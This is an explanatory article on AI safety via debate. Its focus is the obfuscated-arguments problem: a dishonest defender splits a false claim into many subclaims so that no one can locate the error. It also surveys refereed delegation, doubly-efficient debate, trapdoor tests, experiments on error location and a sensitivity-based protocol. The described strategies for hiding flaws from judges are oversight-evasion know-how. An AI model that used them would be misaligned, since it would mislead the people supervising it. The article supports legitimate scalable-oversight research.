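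A test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. One such test uses the fact that, for every odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^76 by 77 leaves a remainder of 9, so 77 can't be prime. This calculation doesn't require knowing that 77 is 7 × 11. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, refines this idea and works for enormous numbers.

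Now suppose a defender claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the defender picks some number X below the square root and asserts:

(1) RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
(2) RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

The defender chooses X so that, as far as anyone can tell, the smaller prime is equally likely to be in either range. (Barnes and Christiano divide all possible factors at X. Stopping at the square root ensures that exactly one subclaim is false, because the larger prime is always above it.)

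The challenger has run the test, so it knows that one of the two subclaims is false. But if it could reliably tell which one, it could also factor RSA-2048, because each correct choice would halve the range and about 1,024 of them would narrow it to a single number. The chance of guessing them all is one in 2^1024. The defender only has to name a new dividing point in each round, which takes almost no work.

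The challenger could instead try presenting its own proof, which also has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and if it is true, the test is always right when it reports that a number isn't prime. The challenger can then say that because its own proof is sound, one of the two parts of the defender's argument must be wrong, though it doesn't know which. But the defender can say the same about the challenger's proof.

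Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The challenger could probably convince a judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, the judge can take nobody having found a mistake in the proof as good evidence that there isn't one, but can conclude very little from nobody having found a factor. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just verify every step of the honest proof, which would be enough if the proof were short.

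The example is still useful because many other questions have the same form. Barnes and colleagues describe the general case, in which someone can prove that an object with a certain property exists but can't produce one. A dishonest defender denies that it exists, divides the places it could be into groups, and claims that each group is empty. An honest challenger knows that one of these claims is false but has to choose among them at random.

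### Statements that are as likely true as false

Factoring isn't essential to the trick. The construction from formal logic, in which a defender supports a false claim F with statements that are about 50% likely to be true, produces the same problem for any false claim. After two rounds, the defender has relied on statements A, B and C and made four subclaims. Which one is false depends only on whether those statements are true:

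| Is A true? | Is the next statement true? | The only false subclaim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| Yes | C is false | If C implies (A implies F), then A implies F |
| No | B is true | B implies A |
| No | B is false | If B implies A, then A |

If A, B and C are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, each subclaim has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 leaves, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

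In the first round, the challenger needs to know whether A is true, and in the second, whether B or C is true, depending on the branch. Its knowledge that F is false doesn't help it choose, however many proofs of this it has, because the defender can pick statements unrelated to anything either debater has studied.

An argument made of arbitrary statements would look absurd in ordinary language, so a persuasive defender has to choose subclaims more carefully. Barnes and Christiano recommend a subclaim that is probably true if the defender's answer is right, but only about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should be important enough to support the answer if everyone assumes it is true, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say.

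### An error spread over many intervals

A defender can also divide a visible error into pieces too small to notice. In an example by Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count things exactly in short intervals but have only a rough method for longer ones. They also happen to know the exact count for one very long interval.

Suppose this interval contains 5,000 objects and consists of 1,024 short blocks that the debaters can count exactly. The defender claims there are 5,008. It estimates the two halves with the rough method and gets 2,510 and 2,494, which add up to 5,004. That is 4 short of its claim, so it adds 2 to each estimate and asserts that the halves contain 2,512 and 2,496.

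Suppose the true counts are 2,507 and 2,493. Both subclaims are then too high, so the challenger can safely dispute either one. But it can't know this, because its own rough estimates are also 2,510 and 2,494, and differences this small are well within the method's usual error.

The excess in the disputed half is about 4 after one round, 2 after the next and 1 after the third. From then on, there is often only one extra object left to find, and the challenger has to guess which half it is in. Seven more coin tosses bring the debate down to a single block, and the chance of reaching an error is about 1 in 128. (This assumes that the rough method is fairly accurate. If it isn't, the defender introduces more errors of its own, and they make the false claim easier to catch.)

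Barnes and colleagues state this as a general rule. Each random choice puts half of the remaining errors out of reach, so the challenger will probably find none if there are many more rounds than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

If the variance of the rough method's error is proportional to the interval's length, the defender's adjustment becomes harder to notice with every round. Each halving of the interval shrinks the method's typical error by only about 29%, while the adjustment shrinks by 50%.

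### What the judge sees

In all of these cases, the challenger can tell the judge that the argument is wrong but not where the error is. The judge can't accept this objection on its own, because a dishonest challenger could also make it against a long, correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano compare an honest argument with a dishonest one. In both cases, the judge sees a large argument that a few mistakes would invalidate. The defender says a mistake is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the challenger says it is too likely. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

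Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps and the dishonest one has a single mistake. A judge who thinks the defender is equally likely to be honest or dishonest checks 100 random steps and finds no mistake. The probability that the argument is honest rises only from 50% to about 53%. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check nearly 950 steps. With that much time, there would be little point in recursion, because both debaters could write out their whole argument and an AI trained to imitate a human judge could check every step.

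Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument usually isn't the reason the debater came to believe its conclusion, but this can also be true of an honest argument. An experienced physicist may see the answer almost at once, using shortcuts learned from many similar problems. To convince a layperson, they have to justify those shortcuts or build a much longer argument without them. Length and complexity don't distinguish the two kinds either, since honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and depended on many claims.

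How often obfuscation will matter depends on the same gap between what experts know and what they can explain. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident on many more questions than they can answer with a 90% reliable argument that a layperson could check. An AI may have efficient concepts of its own that let it answer a question quickly but don't help it find a mistake in an argument that uses human concepts. If the AI could find any mistake in a particular argument, its silence would be good evidence that the argument is sound. But it might not be able to convince the judge that it has this ability, and then the judge would have no reason to treat its silence as evidence.

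Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest people could often create such situations in ordinary-language debates about physics. They expected similar trouble for iterated amplification, where an AI may get a wrong answer by breaking a question into subquestions it doesn't know how to answer.

### The limit at MA

In 2019, researchers hoped that debate could establish any answer supported by an argument whose individual steps people could understand, even if the whole argument was exponentially long. The results for PSPACE and NEXP encouraged this hope. The researchers knew that real debaters wouldn't have unlimited computing power, but thought their internal representations might be clever enough to let them navigate an enormous argument.

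By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a powerful wizard who may be lying, and Arthur is a king with limited time, who can toss coins to decide what to check. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if it meets two conditions:

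- If the answer is yes, Merlin can write a proof of polynomial length that Arthur accepts with probability greater than 2/3.
- If the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof Merlin might write with probability less than 1/3.

Arthur can make his error as small as he likes by repeating the check and taking a majority vote. Without the coin tosses, this would be the class NP.

The important restriction for debate is that Merlin's proof must be short enough to write down. If the challenger can't tell which branch is false, recursion gives the judge little more than a random sample of the argument's steps. The judge can rely on that sample only if there are few enough steps to check thoroughly, or if a wrong argument would have to contain many mistakes. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments this short or this robust.

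MA still includes many arguments that are far too long for an unaided person to check. But the arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters, and the original aim was to supervise everything a model had learned from that training. Barnes and Christiano present the limit as part of an analogy with complexity theory. They describe what their mechanism could achieve, but don't prove that no other protocol can do better.

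### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

One reader of the 2020 account suggested that the honest challenger start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The challenger would then no longer have to locate the mistake.

This would probably work for RSA-2048. The challenger could explain that splitting the possible factors into ranges would let anyone "prove" that any number nobody could factor was prime. It could also explain why checking that the test is correct is much easier.

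One of the researchers agreed that such a debate was the obvious next step but worried that the reasons for suspicion would often be hard to defend. A physicist might only be able to say that they have solved many problems and that this approach feels likely to get messy, while another feels cleaner. That judgement may be very reliable, but debate is badly suited to it because it comes from experience rather than from steps a layperson could check. The researcher mentioned *imitative generalisation*, a different approach that tries to let people supervise what a model has learned from patterns in data.

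The reply also pointed out that a dishonest argument can succeed without fooling the other expert. The challenger may find it very suspicious but be unable to explain why to the judge. So the proposal helps when there is a clear explanation of why mistakes in a certain kind of argument are hard to find. The researchers hadn't found such an explanation for the physics questions.

### When both sides have run the same program

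Finding the false part is much easier when both sides have carried out the same computation. The challenger can then compare the defender's intermediate results with its own.

*Refereed delegation* works this way, and Arun and colleagues adapted it for disputes over neural networks. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum study a client with a weak computer who sends a program to several servers. They prove that the client can always identify the right result if at least one server is honest. If two servers disagree, a referee repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one on which they differ, then carries out that step itself.

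The states may be far too long to send, so the servers send short fingerprints called hashes. It has to be practically impossible to find two different states with the same hash, so that a server that has sent a hash can't later switch to a state that differs by even one bit. For computations, this is an alternative to cross-examination.

The referee doesn't need the whole state to check the final step either. In the version described in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a server supplies a record of the few pieces of memory the step reads or changes, along with enough hashes to show they belong to the agreed state. The referee uses these to calculate the hash of the next state. A false record can pass this check only if someone has found two pieces of data with the same hash.

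For a computation of a trillion steps, halving takes about 40 rounds. The protocol in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) needs fewer rounds because one side lists many intermediate states in each round, and the challenger replies with the number of the first state that differs from its own. With 1,000 states per list, the same computation takes about four rounds. The challenger never has to judge which half of an unfamiliar argument is less plausible.

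The main burden is running the program at least twice. Arun and colleagues found that making results identical on different hardware added about 60% to the compute needed to run or train a language model with a billion parameters on one type of processor. Two such runs would take about 3.2 times as much compute as one ordinary run, not counting the compute needed to resolve any dispute. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers, and they found it efficient enough to be practical.

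Refereed delegation also requires everyone to agree on the program in advance. The defender therefore can't obfuscate by choosing a decomposition that neither side understands. However, the method applies only to problems that both sides can solve by running the agreed program. If that program tested every possible factor of RSA-2048, neither side could finish it. *Refereed Learning* adds that existing protocols don't seem to apply directly to testing the properties of a black-box model, which people can query but not inspect.

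### Writing out the whole argument

Even without a program to rerun, people can make the defender write out its whole argument before the challenger chooses what to dispute. One reader of the 2020 account proposed that both debaters write detailed arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. The reader expected that the honest debater would find a contradiction or an unsupported statement. One of the researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debates in practice, but that it wouldn't get beyond the complexity class MA.

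*Doubly-efficient debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes this idea precise. The name refers to the requirement that both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. In the paper's simplest protocol, as in the one for circuits, the defender writes out every step of its work, the challenger points to one that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The challenger makes only one choice, so errors can't build up from level to level. The challenger finds the false step by checking every step in the argument against what came before. This can be tedious, but it never requires more insight than judging a single step.

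A defender can't use this protocol to claim that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing up the possible factors, because it would have to write a line for each of more than 10³⁰⁰ candidates. If it wrote "there is no factor in this range" without support, the challenger could dispute that line as unjustified. But the challenger's proof that the number isn't prime is short enough to write out in full.

If the task takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the extra work is modest unless the constants are large. The judge needs only a fixed number of human decisions, however long the task is. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If human judgement is predictable, the guarantees extend to any problem whose solution people could verify by checking a polynomial number of steps. A version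 for uncertain judgements covers problems in MA, though it needs more human decisions when the result is sensitive to small errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training an AI to draft legal contracts. Every passage can matter, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having lawyers read each contract in full would be far too expensive. In a doubly-efficient debate, the challenger reads the whole contract and a person checks only a small, fixed number of sentences. After training, the two AIs still debate, but no person takes part. People trust the defender's answer if the challenger doesn't point out a flaw.

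The debate works only if both AIs can accurately predict what people would decide at each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the AIs' abilities. If a challenger misjudges what people would say about a sentence, it may miss a mistake or dispute a correct step.

The larger burden is the length of the written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to the example of a large software change in their paper on prover-estimator debate. Under doubly-efficient debate, the AI that wrote the code would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. With recursion, it would have to explain only the parts the challenger asked about.

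### How recursion brings the problem back

An AI may need far fewer steps to solve a problem than to explain the solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, considers a model that has learned useful shortcuts from an enormous amount of training data. The shortcuts may be quick to use, but a justification that people could check might be as long as the training data.

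Suppose a model solves a problem in a million steps, each relying on a learned shortcut. Suppose also that fully justifying one shortcut takes another million steps, which people can judge. The complete argument would have a trillion steps, but a debate with two levels needs only about two million. The defender writes out the first million steps, the challenger picks one, and the defender justifies that one in full. The challenger then points to a single step in the justification.

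But the challenger now has to choose from the first list, and its shortcuts may give no answer for some of the steps, or in the worst case for any of them. Suppose the defender has filled in a million guesses and exactly one is wrong. The challenger would have to expand all million steps to be sure of finding it, which brings the total back to a trillion. Two levels are therefore enough for an obfuscated argument.

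The post suggests letting the challenger test whether the defender can solve this type of subproblem at all. The challenger creates a similar problem with a hidden solution, called a *trapdoor*, and asks the defender to solve it. With factoring, for example, the challenger could multiply two large primes and ask which of two ranges contains the smaller one. The challenger knows the answer because it chose the primes, but the defender can only guess. A defender who guessed on 20 such questions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. Wrong answers would give the judge good reason to doubt that the defender knew where the factors of RSA-2048 were.

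A slide from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 conference presentation shows an even simpler test. One debater claims to have an algorithm that reverses the hash function used by Bitcoin and describes it in impressive but meaningless terms. The other supplies a file of inputs and predicts that the algorithm will either take more than an hour or fail on at least one of them. The judge runs the code and it doesn't work, so nobody has to find the mistake in the explanation.

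Tests like these can turn a challenger's suspicion into evidence a judge can use, but only if the challenger can create problems that are as hard as the disputed one and whose answers it already knows. The 2024 post describes cases where the trapdoor method works and others where it doesn't. A challenger can easily multiply two primes to create a factoring problem with a known answer, but it is much less clear how it could build a hidden answer into a new question about physics or law.

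## How well do people and models locate the false part?

The best evidence comes, for people, from OpenAI's debates over physics puzzles and, for language models, from mathematical proofs. Both people and models were better at recognizing that an argument was wrong than at saying where the error was.

### Physics puzzles with lay judges

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no simple, decisive argument for the right answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could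 easily explain why.

The judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. The team wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time, and wanted participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. The team could check this much faster than they could run a statistical comparison with judges who had seen no debate, so they could keep changing the rules. The drawback is that they reported problems and examples instead of success rates.

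By 2020, Barnes and Christiano accepted as judges only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were attentive but not experts. To keep the debaters from arguing over definitions, another person, who had about as much physics knowledge as the judges and did not see the debate, explained what the wording of a problem meant.

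### The water pipes

In the debate about the two water pipes, Beth Barnes was fairly sure that the dishonest argument contained an error but couldn't find it. Written out in steps, the argument went roughly like this:

(1) At a given height, a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster, as long as no energy is lost (Bernoulli's principle).
(2) By this principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
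(3) Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
(4) So one pipe squirts farther.

The perpetual motion objection shows that a correct argument for a difference between the pipes must involve friction or some other loss of energy. This argument doesn't, so at least one step must be wrong or misapplied, but the objection doesn't show which.

### Trees with more than 60 claims

Barnes and Christiano later mapped out dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could have done the same for every physics question they were studying. They saw no way to find the flaws except by looking at every claim in the tree.

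The two mapped honest arguments had about 30 claims each but were less than half expanded, so a complete one would have had more than 60. Even the largest disagreement at a leaf, where one debater gave about a 100% probability that the claim was true and the other gave 96%, gives a judge very little evidence about which debater is right. A judge who started undecided and found that such a leaf was true should become only about 51% confident in the debater who said 100%.

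One reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had spread its doubts evenly over the argument, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. One of the researchers replied, "Not systematically", and added that people might not be naturally very good at this strategy even if AI models could use it.

So a few skilled people could write arguments for false answers and see no quick way to find the flaw. Nobody knows how often an independent physicist would also have failed to find it, or how long the search would have taken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that obfuscation is a likely outcome of debate in some settings, because it "emerged naturally" in this work. That description fits the water-pipe debate better than the trees, which Barnes and Christiano constructed to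 demonstrate the problem.

The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose the branch, so these debates didn't test letting the opponent choose it. But giving the honest debater that choice would not have helped in the water-pipe debate, because Barnes didn't know which step to choose.

### Naming the first wrong step

Researchers can directly measure how well a language model locates errors by giving it a worked solution and asking for the first wrong step. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this task to a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues, who reported that language models could not find reasoning errors but could correct them when given their location.

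Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that leading models of the time struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when they could see a correct solution next to it. The models did better when they first wrote a corrected version of the student's own work, probably because a reference solution can take a different approach from the student's, which leaves nothing to compare step by step. Refereed delegation avoids this problem by having both sides run the same program.

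Researchers now trust newer models enough to use them for measurement. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the earliest wrong step in students' solutions to mathematics problems. It had to ignore later steps that followed correctly from an earlier wrong result. It also had a reference solution, which a challenger in a debate would not have.

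*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) covers how models check proofs in which each step rewrites part of an expression using a stated rule. In one class of checking mistakes, the most common for most models was naming the wrong step as the first error. Models also found it harder to give the details of an error when the stated rule applied but the result was wrong.

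Suppose a step turns 2(x + 3) into 2x + 3 and cites the rule a(b + c) = ab + ac. The rule applies, so the checker has to work out the correct result, 2x + 6, to find the error. If the step had cited a rule unrelated to brackets, the checker could have rejected it without calculating anything.

### Detecting an error and locating it

Wang and colleagues measured both skills on the same proofs. GPT-4o wrote proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory and for 200 university-level problems, and experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed proof. Six models then read the proofs and had to answer with either "correct" or a step number.

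GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. On the olympiad set, it correctly judged whether a proof was sound 88.3% of the time, but its score fell to 72.3% when it also had to identify the faulty step in flawed proofs. Adding this requirement lowered the accuracy of all six models on both sets, by 7.5 to 23 percentage points.

These scores include sound proofs, which have no wrong step to find. The table separates sound proofs from flawed ones for GPT-5.4, first alone and then as part of FaithSieve, Wang and colleagues' system. FaithSieve splits a proof into smaller inferences, picks out suspicious ones and translates many of them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

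| Proofs and method | Flawed proofs | Rejected as flawed | First error located | Sound proofs wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 alone | 197 | 189 | 133 | 33 of 153 |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 197 | 189 | 146 | 14 of 153 |
| University, GPT-5.4 alone | 70 | 66 | 42 | 22 of 130 |
| University, FaithSieve | 70 | 64 | 48 | 9 of 130 |

Working alone, GPT-5.4 rejected 96% of the flawed olympiad proofs but located the first error in only 68%. In 56 proofs, it correctly detected an error but pointed to the wrong place. FaithSieve rejected the same number of flawed proofs and located 13 more errors. Its larger advantage was raising fewer false alarms, but it used about 137 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

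The gap also varied by subject. On 40 linear algebra proofs, GPT-5.4 working alone got the verdict right 90% of the time and both the verdict and the step right 87.5% of the time. On 30 convex analysis proofs, the figures were 83% and 50%. These samples are small, but they suggest that how well a challenger detects errors in a subject is a poor guide to how well it can locate them.

GPT-5.4 would probably have done better with more room for reasoning. The models working alone could give only a verdict, and Wang and colleagues capped the answer at 64 tokens on the university proofs.

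Asking the same model repeatedly is less promising. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 200 short reasoning problems, half of them with a mistake in the solution. A single answer was fully right 51.6% of the time, and a majority vote over 241 answers was right 51.0% of the time. On 90 problems, the model gave the same answer all 241 times. A more elaborate method, in which the model challenged, defended and judged up to four suspected errors per problem, reached 55.5%, compared with 61% for FaithSieve.

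The model's mistakes were therefore mostly consistent rather than random. This matters for debate because the two debaters are usually copies of one model, so a challenger may overlook the same step that the defender got wrong. Larger models that reason before answering may not repeat their mistakes as consistently.

A challenger's task is easier than the one tested here in one respect. It can pick any false subclaim instead of having to find the first error, and one wrong step can lead to several false statements later on. In other respects the challenger's task is harder. GPT-4o made its mistakes by accident, while a dishonest defender would try to hide them. The models could also read the whole proof, whereas a challenger in a recursive debate sees a short list of subclaims before anyone has written out the support for them, and has to choose again in every round.

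The results therefore apply most directly to protocols like doubly-efficient debate, in which the defender writes out the whole argument and the challenger chooses once. If GPT-5.4 working alone had been the challenger for the 350 olympiad proofs, and could win only by naming the first wrong step, it would have won 133 of the 197 debates it should have won and disputed 33 sound proofs.

### Asking about the most suspicious subclaim

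No published experiment with language models seems to have measured how often an opponent picks a false subclaim in a recursive debate, though a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. In a 2025 comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes was enthusiastic about more empirical research on making debate protocols work in practice.

The closest experiment with results is in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model can accept the argument, reject it, or ask about the subclaim it finds most suspicious. The first model then defends that subclaim or changes its answer, and this can continue for up to 12 turns.

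If the second model is good at finding weak points, the answers it accepts unchanged should be right more often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and much harder set.

| Answering model and questioning model | Questions | Accepted without change | Right if accepted | Right otherwise |
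| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

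The answers that Haiku accepted were more likely to be right than the others on the easier questions, but less likely on the harder ones. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku objected when it half understood a subject and accepted arguments that it could not assess. If so, treating a weak challenger's silence as evidence for the undisputed subclaims could be misleading.

A challenger may not always need to know the subject, though. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 16% of the 93 chemistry answers, and all of those were right, compared with about 54% of the answers it did not accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that many errors in chemistry are breaks in a chain of reasoning, which a model can expose by asking how one step follows from another. A false statement of fact is harder to catch this way, because the questioner has to know enough to doubt it.

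A much simpler method was also competitive. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and trusted only unanimous answers. This kept 72% of the GPQA questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, compared with 84.2% for Haiku, though it took eight model calls instead of about three. The two methods caught different mistakes. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and questioning flagged eight of those 12.

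This experiment falls well short of a test of recursive debate. The answering model defended the answer it thought was best, so neither model was hiding a flaw. The questioning model was also the judge, and no new round focused solely on the disputed subclaim. Most importantly, the results measure whether the final answers were right, not whether the questioned subclaims were false.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a version closer to the actual rules. A challenger picks one subclaim in each round until the debate reaches a leaf, and a stronger model judges that leaf. Guan and Hou intended this version as a baseline for prover-estimator debate but report no results for it.

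Experiments with prover-estimator debate suggest a more basic obstacle, which is that debaters may not break a claim into relevant subclaims. The debaters were small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, arguing about long reading passages. In a sample debate, the first subclaim did not represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next was not directly related to the first. When subclaims are this loosely connected, a false claim can have only true subclaims, so even a perfect challenger might have no false one to pick.

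Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they did not build a set of decompositions with deliberately hidden flaws. A proper test would need one so researchers could count how often the challenger picked the false subclaim at each level.

### Why ordinary debates don't settle the question

Far more evidence comes from debates in free text. In many of these experiments, the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can support their arguments with verified quotations. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a study in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. They found that judges did significantly better with two debaters than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Later work with language models found that judges became more accurate as the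 debaters became better at winning.

These results are encouraging for debate, but a challenger who has read the story can often find the passage that refutes a false claim, and the difficulty is convincing someone who hasn't read it. In the physics debates, both sides had the same information and still couldn't find the flaw. According to the same talk, Google DeepMind experiments that gave the debaters no hidden text did not produce positive results for debate.

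The verdict also depends as much on the judge as on the challenger. A judge can reach the wrong verdict because the challenger missed the flaw, or because the challenger found it and the judge wasn't convinced. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges without assigning them any prior beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The debaters were the same, so the difference probably comes more from the judges than from anyone's ability to find errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal similarly found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

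Finally, an honest debater can win a free-text debate without finding any flaw in the other side's argument. In the water-pipe debate, the honest side could have ignored the Bernoulli argument and perhaps persuaded the judge by arguing from perpetual motion instead. An experimenter would have counted that win as a success for debate. Under recursive rules, an honest debater with the same knowledge would have had to guess which step to dispute.

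## Can a challenger choose well without knowing which part is false?

A random guess can be good enough if every false claim must have many false subclaims. In October 2026, Li and colleagues built a protocol on this idea. The challenger draws the next subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the defender's answers. If a few errors would be enough to overturn the claim, the challenger points this out and wins immediately.

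In the social science example, an assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and the defender says that 66 of them support the assumption. If the claim of majority support is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false subclaim, even if it hasn't read any of the papers.

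Now suppose the defender says that only 50 papers support the assumption. A single error could overturn this majority, so a random pick might have a 2% chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, the challenger would have to check all 50 papers. Under the new rules, the challenger doesn't have to do this, because a defender whose argument is this fragile loses.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest that must be wrong if the claim is false | Chance that a random pick from them is wrong | Sensitivity (ρ) |
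| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | At least 2% | 50 |
| 51 | 2 | At least 4% | 25.5 |
| 55 | 6 | At least 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | At least 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | At least 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | At least 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is 1 divided by the smallest possible chance of picking a wrong paper. A dishonest defender can lower this number by exaggerating, but doing so gives the challenger more false statements to find.

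Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to reject fragile arguments when the evidence depends on human judgement. People judge imprecisely, so an argument that fails if a single judgement is wrong deserves suspicion anyway.

### The rules of the protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregation rule, the number of rounds and a limit on ρ. Each round then has three steps:

1. The defender lists its subclaims and answers them. It loses if its answers don't yield the claim under the rule.
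2. The challenger calculates ρ. If it is above the limit, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random with the calculated probabilities, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After the last round, the judge decides the leaf claim, and the defender wins if its answer matches the judge's. The protocol needs human judgement only at this point. Arithmetic settles whether an argument is too sensitive, so a challenger can't win by falsely claiming that it is.

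### Sensitive blocks

Under a majority vote, the challenger should pick each supporting paper with equal probability. Finding the right strategy for other rules takes a more general method.

A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing the defender's answers to all of them would change the result. If the defender says 66 of 99 papers support the claim, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. If it says 50 do, each of the 50 is a sensitive block on its own.

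If a claim is false, the defender's wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them must change the result. The challenger doesn't know which block this is, but it can work out all the possibilities from the rule and the defender's answers. It then needs to pick a subclaim at random, using probabilities that give it a good chance of picking a wrong answer whichever block is the actual one.

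To find these, it gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ and solves this problem:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where no weight is negative and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is ρ, the *fractional block sensitivity*. The challenger picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks a subclaim in the block of wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

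For the 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get none. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li and colleagues work with fractions of the literature instead of whole papers and get exactly 4.)

The weights are more useful when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a fossil's claimed age is right if the sample is uncontaminated (A) and at least two of three laboratories dated it correctly (B, C and D). The defender asserts all four. The smallest sensitive blocks are A alone and any two of the laboratories. The best weights are then 1 for A and ½ for each laboratory, so ρ is 2.5. The challenger picks A 40% of the time and each laboratory 20% of the time.

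The challenger has a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim, whether the sample is contaminated or two laboratories are wrong. If it chose evenly among the four subclaims, it would find the contamination only 25% of the time.

### Why no other probabilities would be better

Minimising a sum under constraints like these is called a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Li and colleagues define ρ by the partner of the problem above, which puts weights on the sensitive blocks instead of the subclaims:

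maximise the total weight of all sensitive blocks, where no weight is negative and the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total.

This can be read as the defender's best way to hide its errors. The defender chooses a sensitive block at random, in proportion to these weights, and gives wrong answers to exactly the subclaims in that block. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. In the fossil example, the defender answers A wrongly 40% of the time and each pair of laboratories wrongly 20% of the time. Every laboratory belongs to two pairs, so its answer is also wrong 40% of the time. The challenger therefore has a 40% chance of finding a wrong answer, whichever subclaim it picks.

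The word "fractional" distinguishes this measure from the older block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013, *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*). With only the three laboratories, any two pairs overlap, so block sensitivity is 1. The fractional version gives each of the three pairs a weight of ½, for a total of 1.5.

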